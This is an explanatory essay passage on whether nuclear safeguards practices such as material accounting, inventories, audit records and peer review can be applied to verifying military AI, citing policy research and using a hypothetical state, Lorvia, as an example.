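Material accounting is the part of nuclear safeguards that would be hardest to apply to military AI. If a plant receives 500 kilograms of plutonium and ships out 300, inspectors should find 200. If they find 192, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. But if a government declares one AI model for finding vehicles and an officer copies it onto a memory stick, inspectors will still find one model, as declared. The same is true if a spy steals a copy or a supplier sells one to somebody else.

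Chips are more like plutonium, since a state cannot copy them and only a few companies make the best ones. But inspectors who find every chip in its place know only that Lorvia has not moved them. They cannot tell from this whether Lorvia used the chips to sort crops or to train a targeting model.

Inspectors could tell some similar-looking missiles apart by physical measurement, but an AI model that sorts crops and one that finds vehicles give off no comparable signal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles were identical from the outside, but a detector could distinguish their warheads by the neutrons they gave off. Researchers are developing methods to work out what the numbers inside an AI model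 represent, but Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, say these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Argüello proposes borrowing working habits from the nuclear field but not copying its inspections, warning that military AI may not allow such intrusive checks. Some of these habits transfer to AI better than others.

An **inventory** would list the models, sensitive datasets, versions and suppliers behind systems such as targeting and early warning. "States cannot govern what they have not inventoried," Argüello writes, and this applies to a defence ministry's own software. Parliament can also use the list to ask questions. The list is weak evidence for a foreign government, because no physical measurement can show that it is complete.

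**Audit records** transfer better. They include test results, a log of changes and a note of who decided what. A state could also use digital fingerprints of the records to show outsiders that it had not rewritten them after an accident.

**Peer review** may be the easiest to adopt. Nuclear operators and regulators invite foreign experts to comment on their procedures, without necessarily showing them anything sensitive. Lorvia could let foreign lawyers watch its own lawyers review an imaginary weapon, or let test engineers criticise its plan for trials in snow. The visitors would learn whether Lorvia has a competent process, but not whether its army follows it in war.

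These three habits would mostly help governments control their own systems. That is useful, but it isn't verification in the IAEA's sense, because a government could adopt all three and still hide a secret programme from other states.

### What partial checks could support

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative. States could use imperfect checks for these measures because they have less to gain by cheating on them than on arms control agreements.

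Stray drones would be a good first case for such checks. If the survey drone that turned towards a frigate had been transmitting a fingerprint of its flight log every minute, the frigate's government would know, without having to see the drone's software, that nobody had rewritten the log after the incident.

The same kind of record could help after an attack on civilians. An army could keep its targeting records secret during a war and later open them to a court, a parliamentary committee or a neutral panel. The victims' families would have to wait, but the army would find it harder to change its account in the meantime.

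Checks on large data centres could make export controls more selective. Baker and colleagues argue that the United States might not need to restrict whole countries if it could verify how buyers use its chips. A university in Jakarta, for example, could accept video walkthroughs and audits in return for easier licensing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats such checks as a trial run for wider agreements on AI. The checks could show that a university was not renting out thousands of chips, but they would not detect a small military model, and the American government would have to accept that risk.

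Governments can also take steps now that would make inspections easier if they later agree to them. Harack and colleagues advise against putting AI data centres next to secret military equipment. A country that builds its next centre on a missile base will have a good reason to keep inspectors out, even if it has nothing to hide about its AI.
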